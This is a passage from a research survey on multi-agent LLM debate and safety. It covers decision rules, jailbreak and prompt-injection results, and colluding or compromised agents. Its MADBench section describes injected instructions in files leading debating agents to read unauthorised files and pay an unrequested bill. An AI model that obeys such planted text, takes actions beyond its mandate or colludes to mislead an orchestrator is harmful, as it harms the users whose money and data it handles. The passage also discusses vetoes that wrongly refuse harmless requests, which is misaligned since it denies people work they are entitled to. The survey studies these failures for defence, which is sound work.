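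| How the group settles | Each agent first complies 10% of the time | Each agent first complies 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal convinces the others | 0.1% | 34.3% |
| The majority convinces the minority | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| One harmful answer convinces the others | 27.1% | 97.3% |

If the group follows its majority, debate makes a mostly safe model safer and a mostly unsafe model less safe. If harmful answers are more persuasive than refusals, even a model that refuses 90% of the time becomes much less safe in a debate. Copies of one model are more likely to start on the same side than independent agents would be, so fewer groups start divided and either side has fewer chances to persuade the other.

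In the experiments, no single row of the table held for all models. In the Llama pairs tested by Chern and colleagues, the harmless agent had more influence than the harmful one, but in the davinci pair the harmful agent had more. The neutral davinci agent and the harmless GPT-3.5-turbo agent both started at about 0.20. After two rounds with a harmful partner, the davinci agent scored 0.67 and the GPT-3.5-turbo agent scored 0.17. The safety of an agent's first answer therefore doesn't show how well the agent will resist its peers.

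GPT-3.5-turbo had an instruction to be harmless, a weaker partner, and more safety training than davinci, and the experiment can't show which of these protected it. Its partner, curie, was too weak to follow the self-reflection instructions, and its answers became more toxic when it tried to revise them alone. Chern and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of conversational ability to benefit from debate. On factual questions, greater capability helped GPT-4o resist an adversary that misled GPT-3.5, but a more capable agent could also write a more convincing harmful answer.

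Roles can also change the initial mix of refusals and harmful answers. An agent told to disagree may give a harmful answer that the others could copy, even when all the agents run the same model and would otherwise refuse.

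## How the judge or orchestrator decides what leaves the debate

After the last round of a debate, some agents may have refused a harmful request while others have answered it. The system has to give the user one response, so its rule for choosing that response can stop harmful content or let it through.

### Votes, judges and vetoes

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) sorts these rules into three types. Under a consensus rule, the agents keep talking until enough of them agree, which can mean half, 66% or all. Under a voting rule, they discuss the question and then vote on the candidate answers. Under a judge rule, one agent decides. Of the systems covered in the review *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, 20.6% required every agent to agree, and 13.4% had a judge evaluate the arguments.

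Agents' written answers to a harmful request rarely match, so the agents would have to vote on whether to answer. If most comply, the system still has to pick one answer to deliver.

A judge can choose one side's response or write a synthesis. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, the Multi-Persona judge chose between two debaters, while the last agent in Exchange of Thoughts combined the work of the others. A judge that only chooses can neither add harmful details to a response nor remove them. A judge that writes its own answer can leave out harmful details, or combine details that were harmless on their own. Suppose again that a model should never give away the ending of a mystery novel. One agent reveals only that the murderer is a doctor, and another only that she is the victim's sister. If only one character fits both descriptions, a synthesis that includes both gives away an ending that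 neither response revealed.

The strictest rule gives every agent a veto, so that any refusal blocks the answer.

To compare these rules, suppose three agents each give a harmful answer to 20% of requests, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the three answers is harmful is

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

The chance that two or three are harmful, so that harm wins a majority vote, is

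3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

Harm gets past a veto only if all three answers are harmful, and the chance of that is

0.2³ = 0.8%

Depending on the rule, the same three agents could therefore produce a harmful final answer more than twice as often as one agent alone, or one twenty-fifth as often. But if they all comply with the same 20% of requests, all three figures become 20% and the rule makes no difference. The table also includes two intermediate cases, where the agents share one decision on some requests and decide independently on the others.

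| Harm reaches the user if | Independent agents | Shared decision on 50% of requests | Shared decision on 90% | Always a shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is harmful | 48.8% | 34.4% | 22.9% | 20% |
| Most answers are harmful | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.0% | 20% |
| All answers are harmful | 0.8% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 20% |

With a judge, the result depends on how often the judge passes on harmful content. In the example with independent agents, 48.8% of debates contain a harmful answer, so debate is safer than a single agent only if the judge passes on harmful content in fewer than 41% of those debates (0.2 divided by 0.488), assuming that it never adds any itself. Qi and colleagues measured diffusion rates of 35% to 65% on plain requests, although their agents' failure rates differed from those in the example.

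### Why copies of one model rarely disagree

Many debate systems run every agent on the same underlying model, and copies of a model tend to refuse the same requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each with five random seeds (numbers that determine the model's random choices of words). A rater labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows moderate randomness, 80% to 89% of requests got the same label all five times, depending on the model.

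A vote among copies can therefore change the outcome for only a minority of requests, mostly borderline ones. Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent on 89% of copyright-related requests but on none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A model counted as inconsistent on a request if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. All four models in Larsen's tests had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

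In an example from Qi and colleagues, three GPT-4o agents received a plain request for a phishing email. Each refused in one sentence, almost identical to the others, and the debate ended after one round. Any of the rules above would have produced a refusal. Copies of the same model would agree even more often if they conformed to one another, but could disagree if they had different roles.

Using several models in one debate does not guarantee independent decisions either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses and measured the average correlation ρ between their errors. They then calculated how many independent judges a group of n models was worth:

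n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different developers, but their errors on a safety dataset had a correlation of 0.60, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68.0% of pairs, slightly below their individual average of 71%. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.1 and the vote's accuracy to 71.3%. However, the test had only 300 pairs, too few to establish differences of a few points.

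*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues did not find this for leading models on a general dataset, where the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among Gemini models. In both studies, more accurate models shared more of their errors.

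Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve, even in a large group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Weak models could also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

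### The cost of requiring agreement

A veto also blocks harmless requests. If three independent agents each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests, a veto blocks 14.3% of them, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often a stack of seven jailbreak defences refused harmless prompts when any one defence could block a request. When each defence was tested alone, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%, because some defences changed the text that others then checked. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the stack refused 398 of 400. Five of the seven defences did not reduce the attack's success on their own. Debating agents also change what the others read, so testing each agent alone might underestimate how many harmless requests a veto would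 block.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules and three consensus rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. The agents ran on Llama 3 and answered ordinary questions, but one dataset included questions that the accompanying text didn't answer. The right response to these was to give no answer, the closest thing in the study to a refusal. Consensus rules handled these questions better than voting, and stricter consensus rules did better still. But voting scored higher on the whole dataset (56.7 out of 100, against 43.6 for consensus) because it did much better on the answerable questions. A strict rule may therefore make a system safer partly by making it less useful.

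A veto protects the user only if the agents are willing to object. When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, they often approved every one, and 59% of debates ended without a decision.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a way to require agreement without asking the models to debate or to write matching answers. Their algorithm picks one of k models at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates how likely each of the models would have been to write that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

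(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

where s is the number of models that the designer expects to be safe. Suppose the designer expects two of three models to be safe. One model would write a certain harmful answer with a probability of 0.3, and the other two with a probability of 0.001 each. If the algorithm draws that answer, it accepts it about 1% of the time. After R failed attempts, the system gives no answer at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

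This guarantee does not help if every agent is a copy of one model with the same instructions, because the agents then assign identical probabilities and the algorithm accepts every answer. Kalai and colleagues also expect their method to be less useful against jailbreaks than against hidden backdoors in individual models, since some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Even safe models may word their answers so differently that the system often gives no answer to a harmless request.

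### Scoring the whole debate

Most voting systems count only the answers from the last round, so an agent that gives in to its peers late in the debate changes the result. *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each answer over the whole debate. An answer gets 20 points for every agent that starts with it. In later rounds, it gets 20 points when an agent keeps it and 30 when an agent switches to it, and loses 25 when an agent abandons it. The program divides these points by 2 in the first revision round, by 3 in the next, and so on, because agents are more likely to conform as the debate goes on.

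Suppose five agents must decide whether to answer a harmful request. Four refuse at first and one complies, and after one round of debate two of the refusing agents have switched to complying. A vote on the last round favours complying by three to two. Under Free-MAD, refusing scores

4 × 20 + 2 × 10 − 2 × 12.5 = 75

and complying scores

20 + 10 + 2 × 15 = 60

so the system refuses. The scoring is symmetrical, however. If four agents had complied at first and two of them had then switched to refusing, the system would have delivered a harmful answer even though most agents ended by refusing. Free-MAD also gives extra points for switching because it assumes that an agent changes its mind when it finds a better answer. This is reasonable in mathematics, but an agent might drop a refusal for other reasons.

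Cui and colleagues tested only ordinary questions, so their results don't show how the new scoring would affect refusals. After one round of revision, a standard debate was right 54.1% of the time with majority voting and 61.4% with the new scoring. Telling agents to look for errors in each other's reasoning, and not to follow the majority, raised accuracy to 55.7% with voting and 64.4% with the new scoring. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the decision rule. When half the agents couldn't receive messages from the others, accuracy fell by up to 20% with majority voting but stayed about the same with the new scoring. Most of the datasets had only 80 questions each.

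### A test with an orchestrator

*MADBench* (Liu et al., September 2026) is the most recent direct comparison of debate and a single agent on harmful requests. Its 356 tasks are 100 factual questions, 100 reasoning questions, 56 office, travel and banking tasks, and the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Combining these tasks with different attacks and settings gives 3,958 test cases.

In the standard system, the orchestrator and five equal agents all run on GPT-4o, and the agents debate for one round. The orchestrator condenses the user's request into a short task description and sends it to the agents. They return answers with their reasons and evidence, but only the orchestrator can take actions such as changing files or sending money.

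The attack success rates on harmful requests were 2.38% for the debate and about 2.7% for the single agent. Neither rate can come from exactly 100 results, which would give a whole-number percentage. If each request counted at most once, 2.38% must be one success in 42 or two in 84, and 2.7% must be one in 37 or two in 74. The debate and the single agent may have produced the same number of harmful answers, in which case the amplification factor of 0.88 comes entirely from the different totals.

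The result shows no measurable difference between the two systems, but it can't rule out a fairly large one, because two successes in 84 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 8%.

### Attacks through documents, files and tools

*MAD-Spear* (2025), an earlier study of attacks on debate systems, argues that prompt injection is a more pressing threat in practice than jailbreaks because it is subtler and applies more widely. Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of prompt injection, and debate had a much clearer effect on these than on harmful requests. The table shows some of their results. The single agent's rates are the debate's rates divided by the amplification factor.

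| Attack | What counts as success | Debate | Single agent | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful answer | 2.38% | 2.7% | 0.88 |
| False documents in a database | Wrong answer | 60.38% | 82% | 0.74 |
| Altered tool descriptions | Wrong answer | 49.06% | 56% | 0.87 |
| Hidden instructions to read a file | Unauthorised action | 96.43% | 50% | 1.93 |
| Hidden instructions to change something | Unauthorised action | 78.57% | 64% | 1.22 |

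False documents caused fewer wrong answers in debate than with a single agent, although the debate still got wrong 60% of the questions it had answered correctly without the attack. The comparison favours debate because Liu and colleagues put false documents into the databases of only three of the five agents, leaving two with clean ones, while the single agent had only a poisoned database. Some of the benefit may come from the clean sources rather than from debating.

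One of their examples is the question of which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. The correct answer is John Clauser, but the false documents named John Clarke. The three agents with poisoned databases answered Clarke, the other two answered Clauser, and none of them changed its answer during the debate. The orchestrator chose Clauser because it found no reliable sources for Clarke, whereas a majority vote would have given the wrong answer.

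The office, travel and banking tasks had the opposite result. Liu and colleagues hid instructions in the files and emails that the agents read. They tested attacks with four different aims and measured wrong outcomes, unauthorised actions and cost for each. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the attack affected the debate more than the single agent.

Part of this increase may come from having more agents. A debate counts as a failure if any honest agent reads a file that the task doesn't authorise. The single agent read such a file in half the tasks when the hidden instructions asked for it. If five agents each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, at least one would read the file in 96.9% of debates, almost exactly the rate observed. Real agents aren't independent, but the calculation shows that debate could produce this result without making any agent easier to deceive.

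Having extra agents doesn't explain everything, however. In one banking task, the user asked the system to read a file and update an address. The attacker had hidden an instruction in the file telling the agents to look at an unrelated bill, but never asked for a payment. The bill contained a rental charge of 98.70 and details for paying it.

At first, two of the five agents recommended paying the bill. A third called it unrelated to the address change, a fourth said it might be relevant, and the fifth wanted only to update the address. After one round of debate, all five supported updating the address and paying the bill. The orchestrator then sent the money and described the payment as part of the user's request. The single agent had also read the bill but only updated the address.

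In the Nobel Prize example, two agents still disagreed with the majority at the end, so the orchestrator could compare the evidence on both sides. In the banking task, the bill was genuine and no agent still objected to the payment, so the orchestrator would have had to detect on its own that the user had never asked for a payment.

Some unauthorised actions do less harm. In two attacked debates about a factual question, the orchestrator answered correctly but also created a file containing its answer or analysis. This counts as an unauthorised change because the user hadn't requested a file.

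### Compromised agents and a compromised orchestrator

Liu and colleagues also replaced the instructions of one to three of the five agents. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong when the compromised agents argued for the same wrong answer and when each chose its own.

| Compromised agents | Same wrong answer | Own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% |
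| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Three colluding agents did the most damage, but chance and the wording of the instructions also affect these figures. A single compromised agent has no one to collude with, so collusion can't explain the gap between 14.81% and 7.55%. When three compromised agents sent different claims to different peers, only 5.66% of correct answers became wrong.

Honest agents rarely switched to a wrong answer in any version of the attack, so the outcome depended largely on how the orchestrator weighed the responses. In one run, a system had to name the highest-grossing film of all time. Two honest agents first answered *Avatar*, while three colluding agents insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. After the debate, the honest agents no longer supported either film, and the orchestrator chose *Avengers: Endgame* because the majority supported it. In another run, three compromised agents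 ended up naming *Titanic*, but the honest agents kept supporting *Avatar* with evidence, and the orchestrator chose *Avatar*.

More rounds of debate didn't help, as the share of correct answers that became wrong under collusion was 28.30% after one round, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three.

Newer models did much better against three colluding agents, though this test measures accuracy rather than refusals. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 3.28% is consistent with two wrong answers out of 61. Liu and colleagues found similar rates for GPT-4o, from 1.89% to 3.77%, when compromised agents pursued goals other than changing the answer. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary variation between runs.

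When Liu and colleagues compromised the orchestrator, every correct answer became wrong, because they had told it to ignore the debate and return a wrong answer they had chosen. A system that counts votes with ordinary code has no model at that step to receive such instructions, but it would have returned the majority's wrong answer in the Nobel Prize example.

### Why the results differ from those of Qi and colleagues

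Qi and colleagues found that debate made GPT-4o's answers to plain harmful requests more harmful, while Liu and colleagues found no measurable difference. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues did not assign roles in their debates.

When making the final decision, the orchestrator has instructions to inspect the agents' responses and evidence, and it is free to refuse. In Qi and colleagues' version of Multi-Persona, the judge had instructions never to refuse. Checking evidence probably doesn't stop harmful answers, though. It can expose a false claim about a Nobel Prize, but accurate instructions for something harmful would pass the same check. Since the orchestrator's instructions don't mention safety, its protection against harmful requests probably comes from GPT-4o's own safety training. That training can lead to a refusal when the orchestrator writes the task description, when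 the agents respond, or when the orchestrator writes the final answer.

The two studies also differed in their requests and scoring. Liu and colleagues did not report harmful responses from earlier in the debate, so their orchestrator may have removed some that Qi and colleagues' worst-response score would have included. Even the final-answer results may be compatible in some cases. For example, GPT-4o's average of 1.10 in ChatEval on Harmful Generation could mean that 2.5% of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1, a rate close to the 2.38% that Liu and colleagues measured.

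Researchers could isolate the effect of the final decision by saving the last-round responses from one set of debates, giving them to an orchestrator and to a judge that must choose a side, and applying a veto rule to the same responses. Neither study did this for harmful requests.

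## Debate designed to make answers safer

Agents in an ordinary debate try to improve an answer, and accurate instructions for something harmful can look like a good answer. Some researchers have instead assigned agents to look for harm. In the mystery-novel example, an agent looking for spoilers would object to naming the murderer at all, rather than argue about the motive. Only that objection gives the first agent a reason to withdraw its answer.

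### How RedDebate works

In RedDebate (Asad et al., June 2025, revised 2026), three agents running on three different models answer a harmful request. They then read each other's answers, consider how safe those answers are, and revise their own, for three rounds in total. The system has no judge and produces no single final answer, so its error rate is the share of the debating agents' responses, across all rounds, that the classifier LlamaGuard labels unsafe.

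LlamaGuard labels the responses only after the debate ends. If any are unsafe, GPT-4o-mini writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which the agents can use when they debate later requests.

Asad and colleagues tried three kinds of debate. In a peer debate, all the agents have the same role. In a devil-and-angel debate, one agent answers, a devil objects to the answer, and an angel supports it. In the third kind, GPT-4o-mini joins the three agents as a Socratic questioner, asking them to justify their answers and pointing out assumptions. In one published debate, it asked how the agents could prevent misuse of information they had called educational, and the agent responsible rewrote its answer.

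The table gives error rates (%) on the direct harmful requests in HarmBench, before the researchers added any memory. They tested two groups of models. The first was Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the second was Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B).

| Strategy | Mistral | Llama | Phi | Mistral group | Gemma | Qwen | R1-8B | Gemma group |
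|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.5 | 21.9 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 44.8 | 44.4 |
| Revising alone | 48.5 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 43.2 | 37.0 |
| Peer debate | 37.2 | 21.3 | 27.9 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 35.1 | 40.1 | 34.7 |
| Devil and angel | 36.3 | 15.6 | 22.8 | 24.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| Questioner | 25.7 | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 28.6 | 33.4 | 28.9 |

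On CoSafe, where the harmful meaning of a request depends on an earlier conversation, error rates started much lower. Debate with a questioner reduced them from 7.4% to 4.5% in the Mistral group and from 8.1% to 5.8% in the Gemma group.

### What the 17.7% and 23.5% reductions mean

On HarmBench, the Mistral group's rate of unsafe responses fell from 38.7% when each model gave a single answer to 21.0% when the models debated with a questioner. It fell to 15.2% when the debating agents also had a memory of written lessons from earlier debates. The paper reports these reductions as up to 17.7% for debate alone and over 23.5% with memory, but both figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are about 46% and 61%.

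Part of the improvement came from giving the models another attempt. When the models in the Mistral group revised their own answers without reading anyone else's, their error rate fell to 32.9%. The debate and the questioner account for the remaining 11.9 of the 17.7 points of improvement in that group, and for 8.1 of 15.5 points in the Gemma group.

Peer debate was only 4.1 points better than revising alone in the Mistral group and 2.3 points better in the Gemma group. Gemma did equally well either way, and Llama, the safest model in its group, did slightly better without its peers. The larger gains came when GPT-4o-mini asked questions. Asad and colleagues didn't test a questioner with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the other agents contributed to those gains.

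To check whether the questioner had to be a strong model, they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Llama model. Between the first and third rounds, the error rate still fell from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen. R1-8B improved less, from 66.8% to 57.9%, and its first-round rate was much higher than the 44.8% it had when answering once. Neither of those answers followed any discussion, so the test conditions may have differed.

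Sampling more answers can't explain the improvement. Asad and colleagues drew five independent answers per request from each model in the Gemma group and counted a request as safe if any of the five was safe. Even on this generous measure, the error rate was 29.7%, slightly above the 28.9% for all responses in the debates with a questioner.

The devil was less helpful. In the Gemma group, devil-and-angel debates did worse than peer debates, and R1-8B did hardly better in them than when it answered once. These debates also had the most changes from safe to unsafe answers. A devil that objects to every answer also objects to refusals, so it can push an agent toward safe or unsafe answers.

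### Changes from round to round

The clearest improvement during a debate came from three larger models: Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 (the full 685-billion-parameter version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in each round of a peer debate without memory on HarmBench.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
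| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

All the debates ran for three rounds, so early stopping doesn't distort these figures. But Asad and colleagues don't report how these models did when revising alone, and some of the improvement might have happened without peers.

Longer debates had mixed results. Between three rounds and five, the error rate over all rounds fell from 28.9% to 26.4% in the Mistral group's peer debates, but rose from 11.7% to 18.4% when the agents also had written lessons. Asad and colleagues describe this as a plateau and recommend three rounds.

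Debate didn't help every model. A version of Llama-3.2-3B without instruction training gave unsafe answers 33.8% of the time in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 38.8% in the third. It largely ignored the other agents' arguments. Chern and colleagues found that a safe partner could make a harmful agent less toxic, but they also suspected that a model needs some conversational ability to benefit from debate.

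Even a debate about safety could turn a refusal into an unsafe answer. Llama and Phi sometimes gave a short, cautious answer first and an unsafe one later. In one published debate, an agent refused while its two peers gave unsafe answers, then gave an unsafe answer itself in the next round. The error rates above include such reversals, so these were less common than changes from unsafe to safe answers.

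Asad and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with strong safety training, alongside Grok-3-mini and R1-8B. GPT-OSS gave unsafe answers about 1% of the time with or without debate, but it usually refused in one sentence and did not try to persuade the other models. In one debate about a false political accusation, Grok-3-mini gave up its harmful answer in the second round, while R1-8B continued despite reading GPT-OSS's refusal. Grok-3-mini also suggested that GPT-OSS explain why the topic was off limits. This single exchange is only weak evidence that a reasoned refusal persuades better than a stock one.

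### What memory adds

Asad and colleagues tested four ways for agents to use lessons from earlier debates:

- Text memory finds the five most relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's prompt.
- Trained memory uses the lessons to adjust a small number of extra weights in the model.
- Combined memory does both.
- Guardrails turn past failures into rules, written as code, that reject a matching request before the agent answers.

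The next table gives HarmBench error rates for debates with a questioner. The last row is for self-critique, in which one agent revises its answers using rules written by people.

| Method | Mistral group | Gemma group |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, no memory | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Debate, text memory | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Debate, trained memory | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Debate, combined memory | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Debate, guardrails | 3.6% | 0.2% |
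| Self-critique, no debate | 15.4% | 8.3% |

Without memory, debate did worse than self-critique on HarmBench. On CoSafe it did better, with error rates of 4.5% in the Mistral group and 5.8% in the Gemma group, compared with 8.1% and 11.2% for self-critique. On CoSafe, a single answer was also at least as safe as one revised through self-critique.

The paper says that debate with memory consistently outperforms self-critique, but trained memory did worse than self-critique in the Gemma group, and text memory was only 0.2 points better in the Mistral group. The debating agents also get lessons about their own mistakes, while self-critique has only general rules. Giving one agent the same lessons and letting it revise alone would show whether debating with peers adds any benefit.

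Asad and colleagues report another test, using peer debates in the Mistral group, that helps to separate the two effects:

| | No memory | Text memory |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Three rounds | 28.9% | 11.7% |

Memory reduced the error rate much more than discussion did. Adding memory to a one-round debate, in which no agent reads another's answer, reduced the rate by 20.3 points. Adding two rounds of discussion reduced it by 7.9 points without memory and 4.8 points with memory, and some of that reduction probably came from the extra attempts.

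The lessons also helped with unfamiliar requests. With lessons from HarmBench, Qwen's single-round error rate on the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak fell from 41.5% to 6.5%. In full peer debates on WildJailbreak with text memory, its error rate was 5.3%. Debate may have produced useful lessons, but Qwen could benefit from them without debating again.

These gains may be partly an artefact of the scoring. LlamaGuard is used both to select the responses that lead to lessons and to score the agents that have learned them. By learning to avoid what LlamaGuard flags, agents could improve their scores more than their safety by human standards. LlamaGuard matched most human labels on RedDebate's own responses, but one version did no better than chance in tests by Lin and colleagues.

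The very low rates for guardrails need further qualification. Asad and colleagues built the Mistral group's HarmBench guardrails from debates on 120 of the 400 requests, and any that were also in the test would have been easier to recognise. They also excluded responses with software errors, which made up 25% of Phi's responses and 21.5% of Gemma's on HarmBench. More importantly, a guardrail blocks the request before the agent answers, so the reduction shows the value of an input filter rather than of discussion.

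### Harmless requests and running costs

A system that learns from unsafe answers might start refusing harmless prompts. Asad and colleagues tested the models in the Mistral group on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. With text memory, the share of prompts that each model fully answered changed by less than a percentage point. With combined memory, which had reduced unsafe responses more, Mistral's share fell from 73.6% to 59.6% and Phi's from 80.8% to 72.8%, while Llama's rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

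Mistral appeared to answer more of the safe prompts with guardrails (80.6%) than without them (73.6%). Guardrails can only block requests, so this increase must have another cause, such as random variation or the omission of responses with software errors. Differences of several points between the other settings may also mean little. No model with memory refused more than 1.8% of 1,000 ordinary trivia questions.

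These tests measure the effect of memory. They don't show whether taking part in a safety debate makes agents more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Three agents debating for three rounds make nine model calls, or 3,600 for all of HarmBench. The questioner adds about 6% to the running time. Ending a debate as soon as every agent gave a safe answer removed 1,686 of the 3,600 calls, but agents whose text memory came from these shorter debates had an error rate of 17.8%, compared with 16.0% for full debates. Some of the useful lessons had come from agents that were safe at first and failed later.

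### Checking a finished response

Several agents can also work together on safety without debating. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the checking of a model's response among three agents. The first works out the intention behind the response, the second infers what the user might have asked, and the third decides whether the response is safe to show. A coordinator calls on each in turn. If the third agent judges the response harmful, the system replaces it with a standard refusal.

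AutoDefense is a filter because its agents never answer the user's request and don't criticise or revise one another's work. They also don't see the user's prompt, so a disguise in it that fooled the original model can't influence them directly, although text in the response still could.

Zeng and colleagues used a jailbreak to ask GPT-3.5 390 harmful questions, five times each. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 55.74% of the time. When LLaMA-2-13B checked the responses, the success rate fell to 9.44% with one agent doing every step of the check and to 7.95% with three agents sharing the steps. Nearly all the protection came from checking the responses, and splitting the check among three agents lowered the success rate by a further 1.5 percentage points. The single agent wrongly rejected 9.24% of 1,000 harmless responses, compared with 6.76% for the three agents.

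With other checking models, using three agents often reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other.

| Checking model | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False refusals, one agent | False refusals, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
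| Mistral-7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Of the nine checking models in the study, only LLaMA-2-13B and Vicuna-33B improved on both measures. For LLaMA-2-7B, adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent cut false refusals from 37.32% to 6.80% but raised attack success from 3.13% to 11.08%, about the same rate as with one agent.

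A single GPT-3.5 agent checking GPT-3.5's own responses reduced attack success from 55.74% to 7.44%, so the model could often recognise harm in a finished response it had produced under a jailbreak. A debate system might similarly get a useful check from the model it already uses.

The check took 2.8 seconds with one agent and 7.0 seconds with three. The harmless responses came from ordinary instructions, such as writing feedback for an employee. False refusals would probably be more common on prompts that only sound dangerous. All the models are now several generations old.

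*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) presents a more recent design that also doesn't use debate. It divides the work among four agents and keeps safety rules in memory. The first agent finds stored rules that match the form of the request, the second chooses between a normal answer, a soft refusal and a firm refusal, and the third writes the response. The fourth reviews the response and writes a new rule if it was unsafe.

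### Debating whether a response is harmful

In November 2025, Lin and colleagues built a system that uses debate only to rate responses other models have written. A critic argues that a response is harmful, a defender offers more innocent interpretations, and a judge scores the response from 1 to 10. Before the debate, the system picks five aspects of safety that suit the case, so that the critic and the defender argue about the same things. The system skips the debate for obvious refusals.

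They tested it on HAJailBench, a collection of 11,100 responses from 11 model configurations, labelled for harm by people. The requests covered 100 harmful goals, both stated plainly and disguised by 11 kinds of jailbreak. With the small model Qwen3-14B in all three roles, the system's agreement with human labels was 0.733 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.759 for GPT-4o rating alone. At mid-2025 prices, rating all 11,100 responses would have cost about $4.60 with the debate and $10 with GPT-4o. An earlier multi-agent rating system running on Qwen3-14B reached only 0.555 at about the same cost as the debate.

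Lin and colleagues also varied the number of rounds:

| Rounds of debate | Agreement with people (kappa) | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

One exchange between critic and defender accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The researchers attribute the slight decline after three rounds to accumulating errors, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

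Disagreement is less dangerous in this kind of debate because the harmful text already exists. A defender who argues for a harmful response can lower the response's harmfulness score but has no reason to add instructions. The agents may instead reach the wrong verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) criticises debating judges for relying only on what their models learned in training. These judges may confidently state false facts about safety, or apply the model's general idea of what is acceptable instead of the rules of the organisation using it.

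Lin and colleagues intended their system for evaluating models, not for blocking responses in a live service. All 100 goals in HAJailBench are harmful, so the test doesn't measure how often the system would block answers to ordinary requests.

### Safeguards for ordinary debates

Designers could add several of these ideas to a debate whose main purpose is to give good answers. The table assumes three agents, three rounds and one judge, for a total of ten model calls.

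| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Extra calls | Tested on debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties in every role | Roles that push agents to comply or to oppose refusals | None | Only in systems built for safety |
| Safety reviewer before the final answer | A judge that passes on harmful content | 1 to 3 | No, only on single models |
| Check on every response | Agents that copy or extend a harmful draft | 9 | No |
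| Hiding the discussion | Users who read harmful drafts | None | Yes, indirectly |
| Stronger underlying model | Weak refusals and easily misled agents | None, but each call may cost more | Mostly on false information |

Adding a safety duty to every role is easy, and critics with protective roles greatly reduced unsafe answers in Zhou and colleagues' system. RedDebate's results are less reassuring, because its agents sometimes dropped a refusal even though they were debating safety. Nobody appears to have added safety duties to the roles in ChatEval, AgentVerse or the other frameworks that Qi and colleagues tested. Agents told to look for harm may also flag harmless requests, especially if any one of them can block an answer.

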